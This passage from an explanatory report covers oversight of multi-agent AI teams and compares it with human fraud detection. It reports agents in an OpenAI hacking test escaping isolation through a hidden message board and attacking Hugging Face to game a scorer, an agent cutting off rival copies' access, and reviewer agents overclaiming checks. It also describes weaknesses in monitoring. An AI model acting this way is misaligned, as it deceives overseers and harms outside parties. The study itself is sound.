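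Ozer and colleagues also told half the teams that a human auditor would review the chat. They expected this to discourage forbidden discussion, but the share of agents that posted about their tasks rose from 3.2 to 6.3 percent. Most posts pointed out the broken test, and some were addressed to the team lead. The agents probably posted more because they saw the audited chat as a way to reach someone who could help. If so, telling peer agents that a human reads their channel may reveal more problems, although very few agents posted either way.

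### Facts that only one member holds

A peer may notice a problem and still fail to change the group's mind. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favor the wrong option, but the facts that only individual members know, taken together, favor the right one. Suppose four peers have to choose between two payment services. All four know the same three points in favor of service A, and each knows a different point in favor of service B. Each peer alone prefers A because they know three points for it and only one for B, but together the peers know four points for B.

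Human groups do badly at such tasks. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review of many experiments, which found that groups discussed shared facts much more than facts that only one member had. They were also much less likely to find the right answer than groups where everyone had all the facts.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test in which groups of four language-model agents discussed two options, in scenarios such as hiring someone or buying a property, and then voted. A group succeeded if at least three agents voted for the better option. Over 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85 percent of the time, while groups running on other models succeeded 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time.

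Most of these groups did no better than guessing. If each agent had tossed a coin, the better option would have won a majority 31 percent of the time. If one coin had decided for the whole group, the better option would have won half the time. The single agent's near-perfect score shows that the problems were not too hard for the models. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) also compares groups with a single agent to separate failures of interaction from failures of individual reasoning.

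The same thing could happen to a warning about the payment code. All seven peers may know that the tests pass and that the new service is faster, while only one has seen a slow confirmation trigger a second refund. If that peer mentions it once and the others return to the passing tests, the warning is on record but doesn't affect the decision. The hidden-profile test had no misbehaving agent, so it measures how well honest peers combine what they know. A peer that wanted to hide the second refund would presumably make the group even less likely to take it into account.

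Telling agents to trust a lone dissenter more would also help a lone liar. In a separate test by Anthropic, an agent had to make decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Because the reports overlapped, the agent could in principle catch the liar by spotting contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made about 85 percent of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent. Agents need a reason to believe one colleague over another, and checking the facts independently can give them one.

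The single agent's success suggests a more direct remedy. Before any discussion, an overseer could ask each peer to write down what it knows, then give all the statements to one agent outside the group. That agent could leave things out, much as an orchestrator can, so the overseer should keep the original statements.

Peers may also know little about one another's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by collaborating very little, and the typical agent wrote most of the code in the files it worked on. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 both shared files widely and finished most of their changes. These figures cover who wrote each file, not who read it, but they give reason to doubt that six peers with access to a file will all read it.

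### Leaders nobody appointed

In the early 1970s, the American political scientist Jo Freeman (not the Freeman behind the centrality measures) wrote "The Tyranny of Structurelessness" about women's liberation groups that had rejected formal leadership. Freeman argued that any group of people soon develops a structure. Friends who talk outside the meetings become an informal elite, and only they know how the group makes its decisions. Because the group never appointed them, it can't remove them or hold them to account. Freeman's remedy was to make the structure explicit by delegating tasks openly, making people answerable for them, rotating them, and giving everyone access to information and resources.

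An agent may become an informal leader if it has more information than its peers, a larger budget or an earlier start, but such leaders seem to be rare in small teams. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) examined 707 runs in which agents without assigned roles shared a forum. In 149 of them, agents gave at least eight instructions to named teammates. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only five of those 149 runs. In one of the five, an agent in a team of five divided the work, set rules and settled disputes for about five hours, and wrote 31 of the 56 instructions. More typically, the agent that gave the most instructions wrote about a third of them.

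An agent can also gain power over its peers by force. Anthropic gave three copies of a model contradictory orders to rewrite the same program in different languages, without telling them about one another. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by taking away the others' access. Behavior depended heavily on the model, and 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In the game-building experiment, by contrast, formally appointing one agent as chief executive and telling the rest to take assignments from it made little difference to the result.

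### How 1,200 isolated agents organized themselves

The largest known case of informal leadership among agents began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran a test of hacking skill. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found and used an improvised message board on a shared internal service, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

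Most of the agents on the board had tasks that probably could not be solved as intended. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents wanted the automated scorer to pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

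Nobody gave any of these agents authority over the others. The board's founder started it by asking for help with its own task. About ten hours later, a newcomer said it had the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and the founder passed on its notes. The newcomer then divided the search for a way to fool the scorer into several projects and assigned agents to them. It had more resources than the founder and also had the founder's information, two of the advantages Freeman wanted groups to spread around.

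Wijk and colleagues estimate that this agent sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20 percent at first and about 5 percent two days later. These estimates are uncertain because they combine two ways of counting assignments. With hundreds of agents on the board, an equal share would have been well under 1 percent. This agent's influence also extended beyond its own messages, because agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work traceable to it.

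Assignments were binding only because other agents accepted them. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) likens the incident to human crowds organizing in a crisis, and describes the result as temporary delegation, not stable rank or enforceable command. Agents also invented rules for holding, vetoing and owning shared work, but did not always follow them. One agent announced a risky step, said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, and waited about 40 seconds. When nobody answered in time, it treated the silence as permission.

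The attack had other coordinators, and most agents didn't need orders to join it. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, participation rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent, though some may have taken part only briefly. The investigators used a model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. By its classification, 97 hoped to learn about the scorer, 25 had received a direct assignment and 21 wanted to help their peers. Watching only the agents that gave orders would therefore have shown how the work was organized, but not why most agents took part.

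It is hard to tell how much the attack depended on its leaders. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, probably because of an outside process. They included all eleven agents that the investigators' analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity then fell sharply, but this could also be because the group had lost many ordinary members and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. By July 13, a different agent was coordinating part of the remaining work. Stopping the leaders might have slowed the group, but the incident gives little reason to think it would have stayed leaderless.

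### Who objected, and who was watching

All the agents could read the board, and many recognized that the attack was outside their task. The attack was hidden only from the humans who could have stopped it. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the board instead, where most of the readers were taking part in the attack.

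A few agents held back. One recognized malicious activity and decided not to join. Another continued the attack but avoided a step that could have disrupted Hugging Face's service. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent or a veto. One agent vetoed the email, saying it would be unwanted contact, and the agent that had asked obeyed. This is only one case, but it differs from the general silence in that an agent explicitly asked for objections and waited for an answer.

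Many agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks in order to get information for the others, so an unwillingness to make sacrifices does not explain why nobody reported the attack. The investigators did not notice agents leaving this work to their peers. In the terms of the volunteer's dilemma, agents often volunteered, but they did so to help the group's project rather than its victims. They even pressed reluctant colleagues to keep their promises to run such experiments. This fits Coleman's account of closure, which predicts that a closely connected group can enforce its rules, though here the rules served the misconduct.

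The search for objections may have missed some or misjudged others, because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. They found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident also ran on this model.

Several safeguards were also absent. OpenAI had turned off its protections against dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the system prompts used in its products, which include instructions to stay within bounds, and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions beforehand. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of some models, but mostly when its staff used them for coding. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents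 broke into Hugging Face. It made that judgment after the incident was known, so it doesn't show how well the monitoring would detect an unfamiliar one.

The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often agents would organize this way in an ordinary product. Most of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and they had unusually large budgets and tasks they couldn't complete honestly. OpenAI also found that agents had begun using improvised channels during training, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had increased as training went on. Teams of agents running on this model were thus more likely than most to find and use a hidden channel.

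Some OpenAI staff knew about such message boards before the attack. An internal team saw an agent using one in late May. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert traced unusual activity to agents in the same hacking test, which were using an improvised board. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the board or understand why the communication mattered. Tests resumed on July 7, and the agents started a new board the next day.

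## Do reviewers and supervisors catch what they are placed to catch?

Reviewers and supervisors often miss the problems they are placed to catch. In a recent test, language-model reviewers approved between 40 and 95 percent of faulty code, and the strictest rejected sound code almost as often as faulty code. A second reviewer adds less protection than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

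### Approval by both or by either

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of combining fallible reviewers in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In what they call a hierarchy, a proposal needs one reviewer's approval and then another's. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, and a proposal that one reviewer rejects still has a chance with the other. If each reviewer approves a certain kind of proposal with probability p, and the reviewers err independently, the chance that the proposal gets through is

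p² in a hierarchy, and 1 − (1 − p)² in a polyarchy.

Suppose two reviewers of the payment code each independently approve 80 percent of good changes and 20 percent of bad ones. If both must approve, 4 percent of bad changes and 64 percent of good ones get through. If one approval is enough, 36 percent of bad changes and 96 percent of good ones get through.

These terms describe the rule for approval, regardless of who gives the orders. A flat team that requires two peers to approve every change is a hierarchy in this sense, and a team with a boss is a polyarchy if either of two middle managers can release code alone.

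The two rules differ only on changes that get one approval and one rejection, so the better rule depends on those changes. In this example, 32 percent of good changes and 32 percent of bad ones get a mixed review. If 900 of every 1,000 changes are good, the mixed group contains 288 good changes and 32 bad ones. Requiring both approvals is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad change is more than nine times the benefit of a good one. That is plausible for code that can refund a customer twice, but less so for the wording of a help page.

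Reviewers may also adjust their standards to the rule they work under. Sah and Stiglitz show that, under some further assumptions, reviewers who choose their own standard set a lower one in a hierarchy because each knows the other will also check. If both reviewers lowered their standards enough to approve 40 percent of bad changes, the pair would pass 16 percent instead of 4. Nobody has shown that AI agents adjust this way, though Shen, Zhu and colleagues suspected that coders did something similar when they knew a reviewer would see their work.

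### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

The 4 percent figure assumes that the reviewers err independently. If they err on exactly the same changes, the second opinion always repeats the first, and both rules pass 20 percent of bad changes. Most pairs of reviewers fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for this. If two reviewers wrongly approve bad work with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), the chance that both approve is

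p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

The table applies this to the reviewers of the payment code, with the same correlation for good and bad changes.

| Correlation of errors | Bad changes passed, both must approve | Bad changes passed, either may approve | Good changes passed, both must approve | Good changes passed, either may approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 36% | 64% | 96% |
| 0.39 | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% |
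| 1 | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

The middle row uses the average correlation that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured among nine models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding for each whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgment as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. For a panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes it is worth is

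n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 count for about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality who all agreed would almost certainly have been right. Some of the sentence pairs they judged are ambiguous even to people, so judges may do better on clearer questions.

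Correlations between pairs of models can still understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models. Every model failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, compared with the 2.3 percent predicted from pairwise correlations. These models were answering questions rather than reviewing work, but a reviewer that can't solve a problem may also struggle to spot errors in another's solution.

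Copies of one model can be even more alike. When Anthropic started 30 copies at once on a project to build a game, 18 gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, and more than half built one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects then ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another. Given these results, it is unsafe to count six approvals from copies of one model as six independent opinions. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that in automated science, the reviewer usually comes from the same model family as the agent whose work it reviews.

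### A different model or a different source

A reviewer from another developer may still make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors.

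Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families helps, using 15 models and reading each model's judgments from its internal activity. With one method, pairs from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but they accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9 against 9.8 percent of the time). With another method, pairs from different families accepted the same false claim slightly more often than pairs from the same family. The formula shows why the benefit is small. If two reviewers each approve 20 percent of bad changes, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both approve from about 10 to 8 percent. Halving each reviewer's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers that share to about 4 percent, so an accurate second reviewer helps more than one that is merely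 different.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a larger benefit in a small experiment with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model.

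*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) measured how often two reviews both approved an unsafe proposal. Giving the second reviewer its own source of evidence helped much more.

| Second review | Same source of data | Independent source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Model from another family | 62.9% | 22.9% |

The reason is clearest for proposals based on out-of-date data. Two different models both approved 82 percent of the unsafe proposals when they read the same stale source, but only 7 percent when one of them read an independent source. The independent source helped much less when every source was degraded, and the models then both approved 41 percent. For the payment code, this suggests that one reviewer should run its own test of a slow confirmation, since two reviewers who read the worker's test log could both overlook anything missing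 from it.

### How often reviewers pass bad work

An error rate of 20 percent is optimistic for the reviewers in the largest recent test. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten current models review code that ten models had written and submitted as finished. Each reviewer judged 1,090 wrong programs and 1,090 correct ones, without knowing which model had written them. The table shows four of the ten reviewers.

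| Reviewer | Wrong programs approved | Correct programs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 42% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of the ten at telling wrong programs from correct ones. If two reviewers like it erred independently and both had to approve, they would still pass 59 percent of wrong programs and 85 percent of correct ones. Under the same conditions, two reviewers like GPT-6 Astra would pass 16 percent of wrong programs but only 17 percent of correct ones. Combining reviewers can make a team stricter or more lenient, but if each reviewer barely distinguishes good work from bad, the team can't do much better.

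These were hard cases, because every wrong program had already got past its author and often the author's own tests. An ordinary sample of work would contain more obvious mistakes, but a team needs a reviewer to catch the ones that authors miss.

Self-review was usually no safer. The three GPT models approved 68 to 82 percent of their own wrong programs, compared with 37 to 52 percent of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 also approved more of its own, 91 percent compared with 75 percent, while most of the other models showed little or no difference. The reviewers didn't know who had written the code, so deliberate favoritism is an unlikely explanation. A model that misreads a request when writing the code may well misread it the same way when reviewing.

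AI code reviewers catch somewhat more wrong changes at higher effort. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes to Django, a web framework. The models accepted 65 to 78 percent of the 55 wrong changes at low effort and 45 to 51 percent at high effort. However, for 32 of the 55, the original request may not have required the behavior that the failing test checks, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. Two of the three authors work for a company whose product includes this kind of review.

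Results from deployed systems can be just as poor. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge that checked the conversations of an ordering agent for restaurants in Southeast Asia. In one batch, the judge caught two of the nine kinds of failure that human readers identified. In another, it flagged nothing, though human readers confirmed 23 separate defects.

Reviewers seem to do better with a narrow question. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 programs that they had written and that a formal proof had shown to be insecure. When asked specifically to look for security flaws, they recognized 70 of the programs as vulnerable. The test included no secure programs, so it doesn't show how often the models would wrongly flag safe code. Still, "Can a slow confirmation cause a second refund?" is probably a better question for a reviewer than "Is this correct?"

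### What a rejection does to the work

Catching an error helps only if the revision fixes it. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, gave one model's answers to 100 mathematics problems to different reviewers. When the model reviewed its own answers, it rejected 85 percent of the wrong ones, but also 35 percent of the correct ones. A reviewer from another model family rejected 56 percent of the wrong answers and 2 percent of the correct ones. After revision, accuracy rose from 52 to 64 percent with the outside reviewer and to 58 percent with self-review, though the self-review gain could be due to chance.

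Self-review would have done more damage if the model had acted on it more often. The review rejected 18 correct answers, but the model changed only three of them, and all three became wrong. Agreement between reviewers can make such damage more likely. In *CMIP-Forge* (2026), a system for climate research, two reviewers made the same false criticism, and the worker deferred to them and broke correct code.

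Agachan and colleagues tested what happens when a worker has to comply. Their two teams wrote business reports about laptops from product listings and customer reviews. Both teams reported on the same 43 products, for 86 runs in total, and each pair of runs used the same models in the same roles. Five language models then graded every report.

The flat team, whose Manager could only comment, scored higher on utility (d = 0.42) and on clarity of writing (d = 0.34). The statistic d is the average difference between paired reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The raw gap in utility was small, at 4.72 against 4.62 on a five-point scale. The hierarchical team used 51.5 percent more tokens (the units of text that models process).

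The loss in clarity appears to come from the revisions. Before the Manager intervened, the hierarchical team's first drafts were statistically indistinguishable from the flat team's reports in length, vocabulary and use of hedging words such as "may" and "could". Second drafts used more hedging words, and the finished hierarchical reports contained 53 percent more of them than the flat team's reports. Each revision the Manager ordered was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity, but the drop is half as large without the three runs in which the Manager asked for more revisions than the rules allowed. Utility did not fall significantly with each revision. In the 11 runs where the Manager never sent anything back, the hierarchical reports did at least as well as the flat ones.

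The revisions changed little of substance. The median revised draft kept 88 percent of the previous draft's text, with softer claims and some added qualifications. So an overseer who sees that a manager rejected one draft and accepted the next can't assume that the worker fixed the problem.

The graders' preferences may explain part of the result. The graders agreed poorly on absolute scores, and language models may dislike hedging more than people do. Two people who compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team had written them preferred the flat team's version in 21 of 39 choices, close to an even split. Hedging can also improve a report if the first draft was too confident.

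Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority improves quality when the Manager can verify the work, but their experiment did not test this. The checkable part of each report was the laptop's specifications, and 85 of the 86 reports restated them all correctly, so a Manager's authority could hardly have improved accuracy.

Cuadron and Gupta found some evidence for the claim in a different setting. They gave coding agents 20 requests in a row, each building on the code from the last, and ran hidden tests after every request. When an agent failed, it was told only that verification had failed and got one chance to repair the work. On average, this chance raised the share of completed sequences from 51 to 59 percent, although the repairs also broke some working code. For two of the models, telling the agent once which tests had failed worked about as well as telling it three times only that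 verification had failed. A manager that rejects the refund code should therefore say which test failed.

### A supervisor who sees only reports

Many supervisors never examine the work and must decide which reports to believe. Anthropic's experiment with four scouts is a simple model of this situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent receiving the scouts' reports made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not observe, and nobody told it that a scout might be unreliable.

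Anthropic compared the listener with two simple policies, one that trusted every report and averaged them, and one that ignored a scout's reports as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the best possible performance in all four scenarios. Mythos 5 stayed just as accurate as the lies became more frequent, so an agent that starts out trusting can still learn from contradictions.

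Reports can contradict each other only if they overlap, as the scouts' did, and in many teams they don't. In the hub team, each of the six workers reports on its own sixth of the code, so a false report about refunds contradicts nothing else that the orchestrator reads. In the layered team, a middle manager could have both of its workers test the same refund. If their reports disagreed, the manager could tell that one was wrong but not which, and would need a third report or its own test to decide.

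The experiment probably makes supervision look easier than it is. The scouts followed a script, so the liar did not adapt to what the others could see. The three honest scouts also reported accurately, while real workers make mistakes that could look like lies or support another worker's lie.

A report can also mislead a supervisor even when every step in it took place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had uploaded the code to the wrong branch, so the person who asked for the change had not received it. The supervisor needed to check the correct branch, and more detail about the tests would not have helped.

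### The reviewer's own position

A reviewer that writes no code can still have more influence on the code than any worker. If one agent reviews all the code, a fault in that agent can let through faults in every worker's part. It can't add faults of its own unless it can also edit the work, as the Inspector that Huang and colleagues added to their teams can.

The approval rule determines how much damage a faulty reviewer can do. Suppose one of the two reviewers of the payment code approves everything. If both must approve, the other reviewer still blocks 80 percent of bad changes, so the share that gets through rises from 4 to 20 percent. If either may approve, as in a flat team where any peer can release code, every bad change gets through.

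Wrongful approvals are also harder to notice than wrongful rejections. When a reviewer rejects good code, the worker who wrote it has a reason to object, and everyone waiting for the code can see the delay. A worker has no reason to complain about an approval and may not know the code is bad. An overseer who judges reviewers by the number of disputes or delays will therefore tend to prefer lenient ones.

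An approval also doesn't show that a review took place. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9 percent of runs. In most of these runs (59 to 96 percent, depending on the model), the agent either claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the gap. Agents in runs with such claims were also more likely to miss planted defects than agents that had opened every file. A log of opened files would show which ones the reviewer skipped, but not whether the reviewer understood the rest.

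In most of the teams described so far, nobody checks an approval before the work moves on. The orchestrator may have formal authority over the refund code, but if it releases whatever the reviewer approves, the reviewer is in effect deciding what gets released. If the reviewer misses a mistake, it may come to light only after other agents have built on it. In Cuadron and Gupta's sequences of requests, agents failed about twice as often when the code they started from was already broken, and they eventually fixed only 14 to 33 percent of the test failures.

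## From which positions has misconduct in human organizations done most harm and lasted longest?

In recorded cases of human fraud, owners and executives do the most harm and go undetected longest. However, a fairly junior person who controls both the work and the records others use to check it can do as much harm. The evidence covers thousands of cases over many years, far more than any experiment on AI agents, but it includes only misconduct that somebody eventually found.

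### Losses by rank

The largest collection of cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* analyzes 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organizations they worked for.

| Rank | Share of cases | Median loss | Middle half of losses | Median time to detection | Loss per month |
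|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | $10,000 to $305,000 | 8 months | $6,300 |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | $30,000 to $564,000 | 14 months | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | $96,000 to $3.2 million | 23 months | $20,700 |

The typical executive's fraud cost more than nine times as much as the typical employee's. It lasted almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much per month, so duration and monthly losses contributed about equally to the gap.

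Rank only roughly predicts how much damage a fraud does. A quarter of employees' frauds cost more than $305,000, while a quarter of executives' frauds cost less than $96,000. In the United States and Canada, the median loss was more than ten times as high for executives as for employees, but in Sub-Saharan Africa it was less than twice as high. Losses also varied with the person's function, with a median of $164,000 in accounting and $50,000 in customer service.

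ACFE's *Fraud at the Top* (2018), which discusses an earlier edition, suggests several reasons for the gap between ranks. Executives have access to more of the organization's assets, may be better at hiding fraud, and can use their authority to override controls. People who had worked for the organization longer also caused larger losses at every rank, perhaps because they knew where its controls were weak.

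The 2026 figures support the point about overriding controls less than one might expect, because examiners named override as the main weakness in 19 or 20 percent of cases at every rank. They could name only one main weakness per case, so override may have played a secondary part in more of the executives' frauds. Still, access to assets may explain more of the gap than the power to overrule people. Access is also easier to measure in an agent team, because an overseer can list each agent's permissions.

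### Who uncovers fraud

Tips exposed 43 percent of ACFE's cases, internal audits 15 percent and management reviews 13 percent. More than half of the tips came from employees. Automated transaction monitoring exposed only about 3 percent of cases, but it was faster, with a median of 7 months to detection compared with 12 months for tips. It may be faster because it catches the kinds of fraud that are easiest to spot.

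ACFE doesn't break down the means of detection by rank, but Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, provide some evidence about fraud at the top. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, drawn from shareholder lawsuits after removing weak suits and cases in which somebody other than management had initiated the fraud. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out whose actions first led to the exposure. At the energy company Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

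About a third of the frauds came to light through the companies' own governance, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17 percent of the rest. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 percent, and industry regulators and the media 13 percent each. Auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose duties include looking for such problems, together exposed fewer than one in five.

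Access to information explains part of this pattern. After allowing for other incentives, Dyck and colleagues found that groups with inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. Rewards also seem to matter. A US law lets people who report fraud against the government keep 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 percent of frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

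People who spoke up often suffered for it. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 percent said their employer had fired them, pushed them to quit or significantly changed their responsibilities. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client, compared with about 15 percent of auditors whose clients' frauds were exposed in some other way. All of these people had decided that speaking up was worth the risk, so those who stayed silent may have expected worse.

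### How much fraud nobody finds

ACFE's figures come from a survey of certified fraud examiners, each of whom described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The figures therefore omit the best-hidden frauds and all those still running. Asking for only the largest case also raises the typical reported loss, because examiners left out any smaller cases they had investigated.

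These omissions could distort the comparison between ranks in either direction. If executives conceal fraud better, more of their frauds are missing, and the true difference in duration could be wider than the reported gap between 8 and 23 months. But organizations may be reluctant to investigate an executive until the losses are large, which would exaggerate the gap in losses. They seem to be more lenient with executives, 12 percent of whom received no internal punishment, compared with 2 percent of employees. Each rank's share of cases also doesn't show how likely people at that rank are to commit fraud, because the survey doesn't count the honest people at that rank.

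*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the share of frauds at large US companies that go undetected. Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms, audited about a fifth of those companies, including Enron. After Enron's collapse in late 2001 destroyed Andersen's reputation, its other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them much more closely. The study includes only frauds that began before the collapse, when nobody could have anticipated the extra scrutiny.

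They made two assumptions: that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, and that the scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. The chance that a fraud comes to light in normal times is then

exposure rate at other companies ÷ exposure rate at Andersen's former clients.

If one in 100 ordinary companies had a fraud exposed and three in 100 of Andersen's former clients did, the chance of a fraud being exposed at an ordinary company would be one in three. The best estimate from the actual data was 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45 percent. It implies that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

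The first assumption has some support, since eight measures of fraud and accounting manipulation showed no sign that Andersen's clients had been worse between 1998 and 2000. The second is probably false, but any frauds the scrutiny missed would make the true chance of detection even lower than the estimate. The definition of fraud is a greater problem, because the lawsuits ended in settlements and no court established that anyone had intended to deceive. Other definitions gave estimates from 29 to 52 percent.

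An overseer of agents could improve on this experiment by thoroughly examining runs chosen at random, which would remove the doubt about whether the examined group was different to begin with. If ordinary checks find misconduct in 1 percent of runs and the thorough examination finds it in 3 percent, the ordinary checks are missing at least two thirds of it.

### Contacts as witnesses

A conspirator's rank matters less for detection if other conspirators can testify. In the 1950s, American manufacturers of heavy electrical equipment secretly agreed on prices that were supposed to be competitive. The case involved 40 manufacturers and more than 20 product lines, according to Open Science ASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*. Geis recounts in *White Collar Crime* that the defendants who appeared in a Philadelphia court in February 1961 included several vice presidents of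 General Electric and Westinghouse, the industry's two largest companies.

In 1993, the sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner used sworn testimony to a Senate committee to reconstruct who had communicated with whom in three of the conspiracies, which covered switchgear, transformers and turbines. Participants with more direct contacts (a higher degree) were more likely to be found guilty, and each contact was a potential eyewitness.

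Baker and Faulkner also concluded that the need for secrecy had shaped the networks more than the need for efficiency. Laboratory studies had found that groups solve simple problems most efficiently by sending information to a central member, and harder problems by letting everyone communicate. The conspirators did the opposite. The switchgear and transformer networks were decentralized, although those products were fairly standard and their prices were simple to coordinate, while the turbine network, which dealt with complex custom-built machines, was centralized. An overseer who looks only for a central member handling most of the communication could therefore miss a group that is coordinating in secret.

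The link between contacts and convictions may partly reflect how the data were collected, because the network and much of the evidence against the defendants both came from testimony. A participant whom no witness mentioned would have had no recorded contacts and little chance of being convicted. The result also concerns who gets caught, and doesn't show that well-connected conspirators did the most harm.

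A contact endangers a human conspirator only by eventually talking. An AI agent's contacts may never volunteer information, as the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's improvised message board showed. But if software keeps a copy of every message, an overseer can find evidence without a willing witness, and an agent with many contacts leaves it in many places.

### Barings and the separation of duties

Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 because of losses run up by one trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson. He had joined the bank in 1989, at 22, in the settlements department, which processes trades after traders make them. According to City AM's *On this day*, he became general manager of a new futures business in Singapore three years later. He was making unauthorized trades and hiding the losses in an error account numbered 88888, so by the end of 1993 he appeared to have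 earned the bank £10 million, a tenth of its profits. Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* puts the loss at £827 million on February 27, 1995, and £927 million after all his positions were closed. A quarter of the losses arose on a single day.

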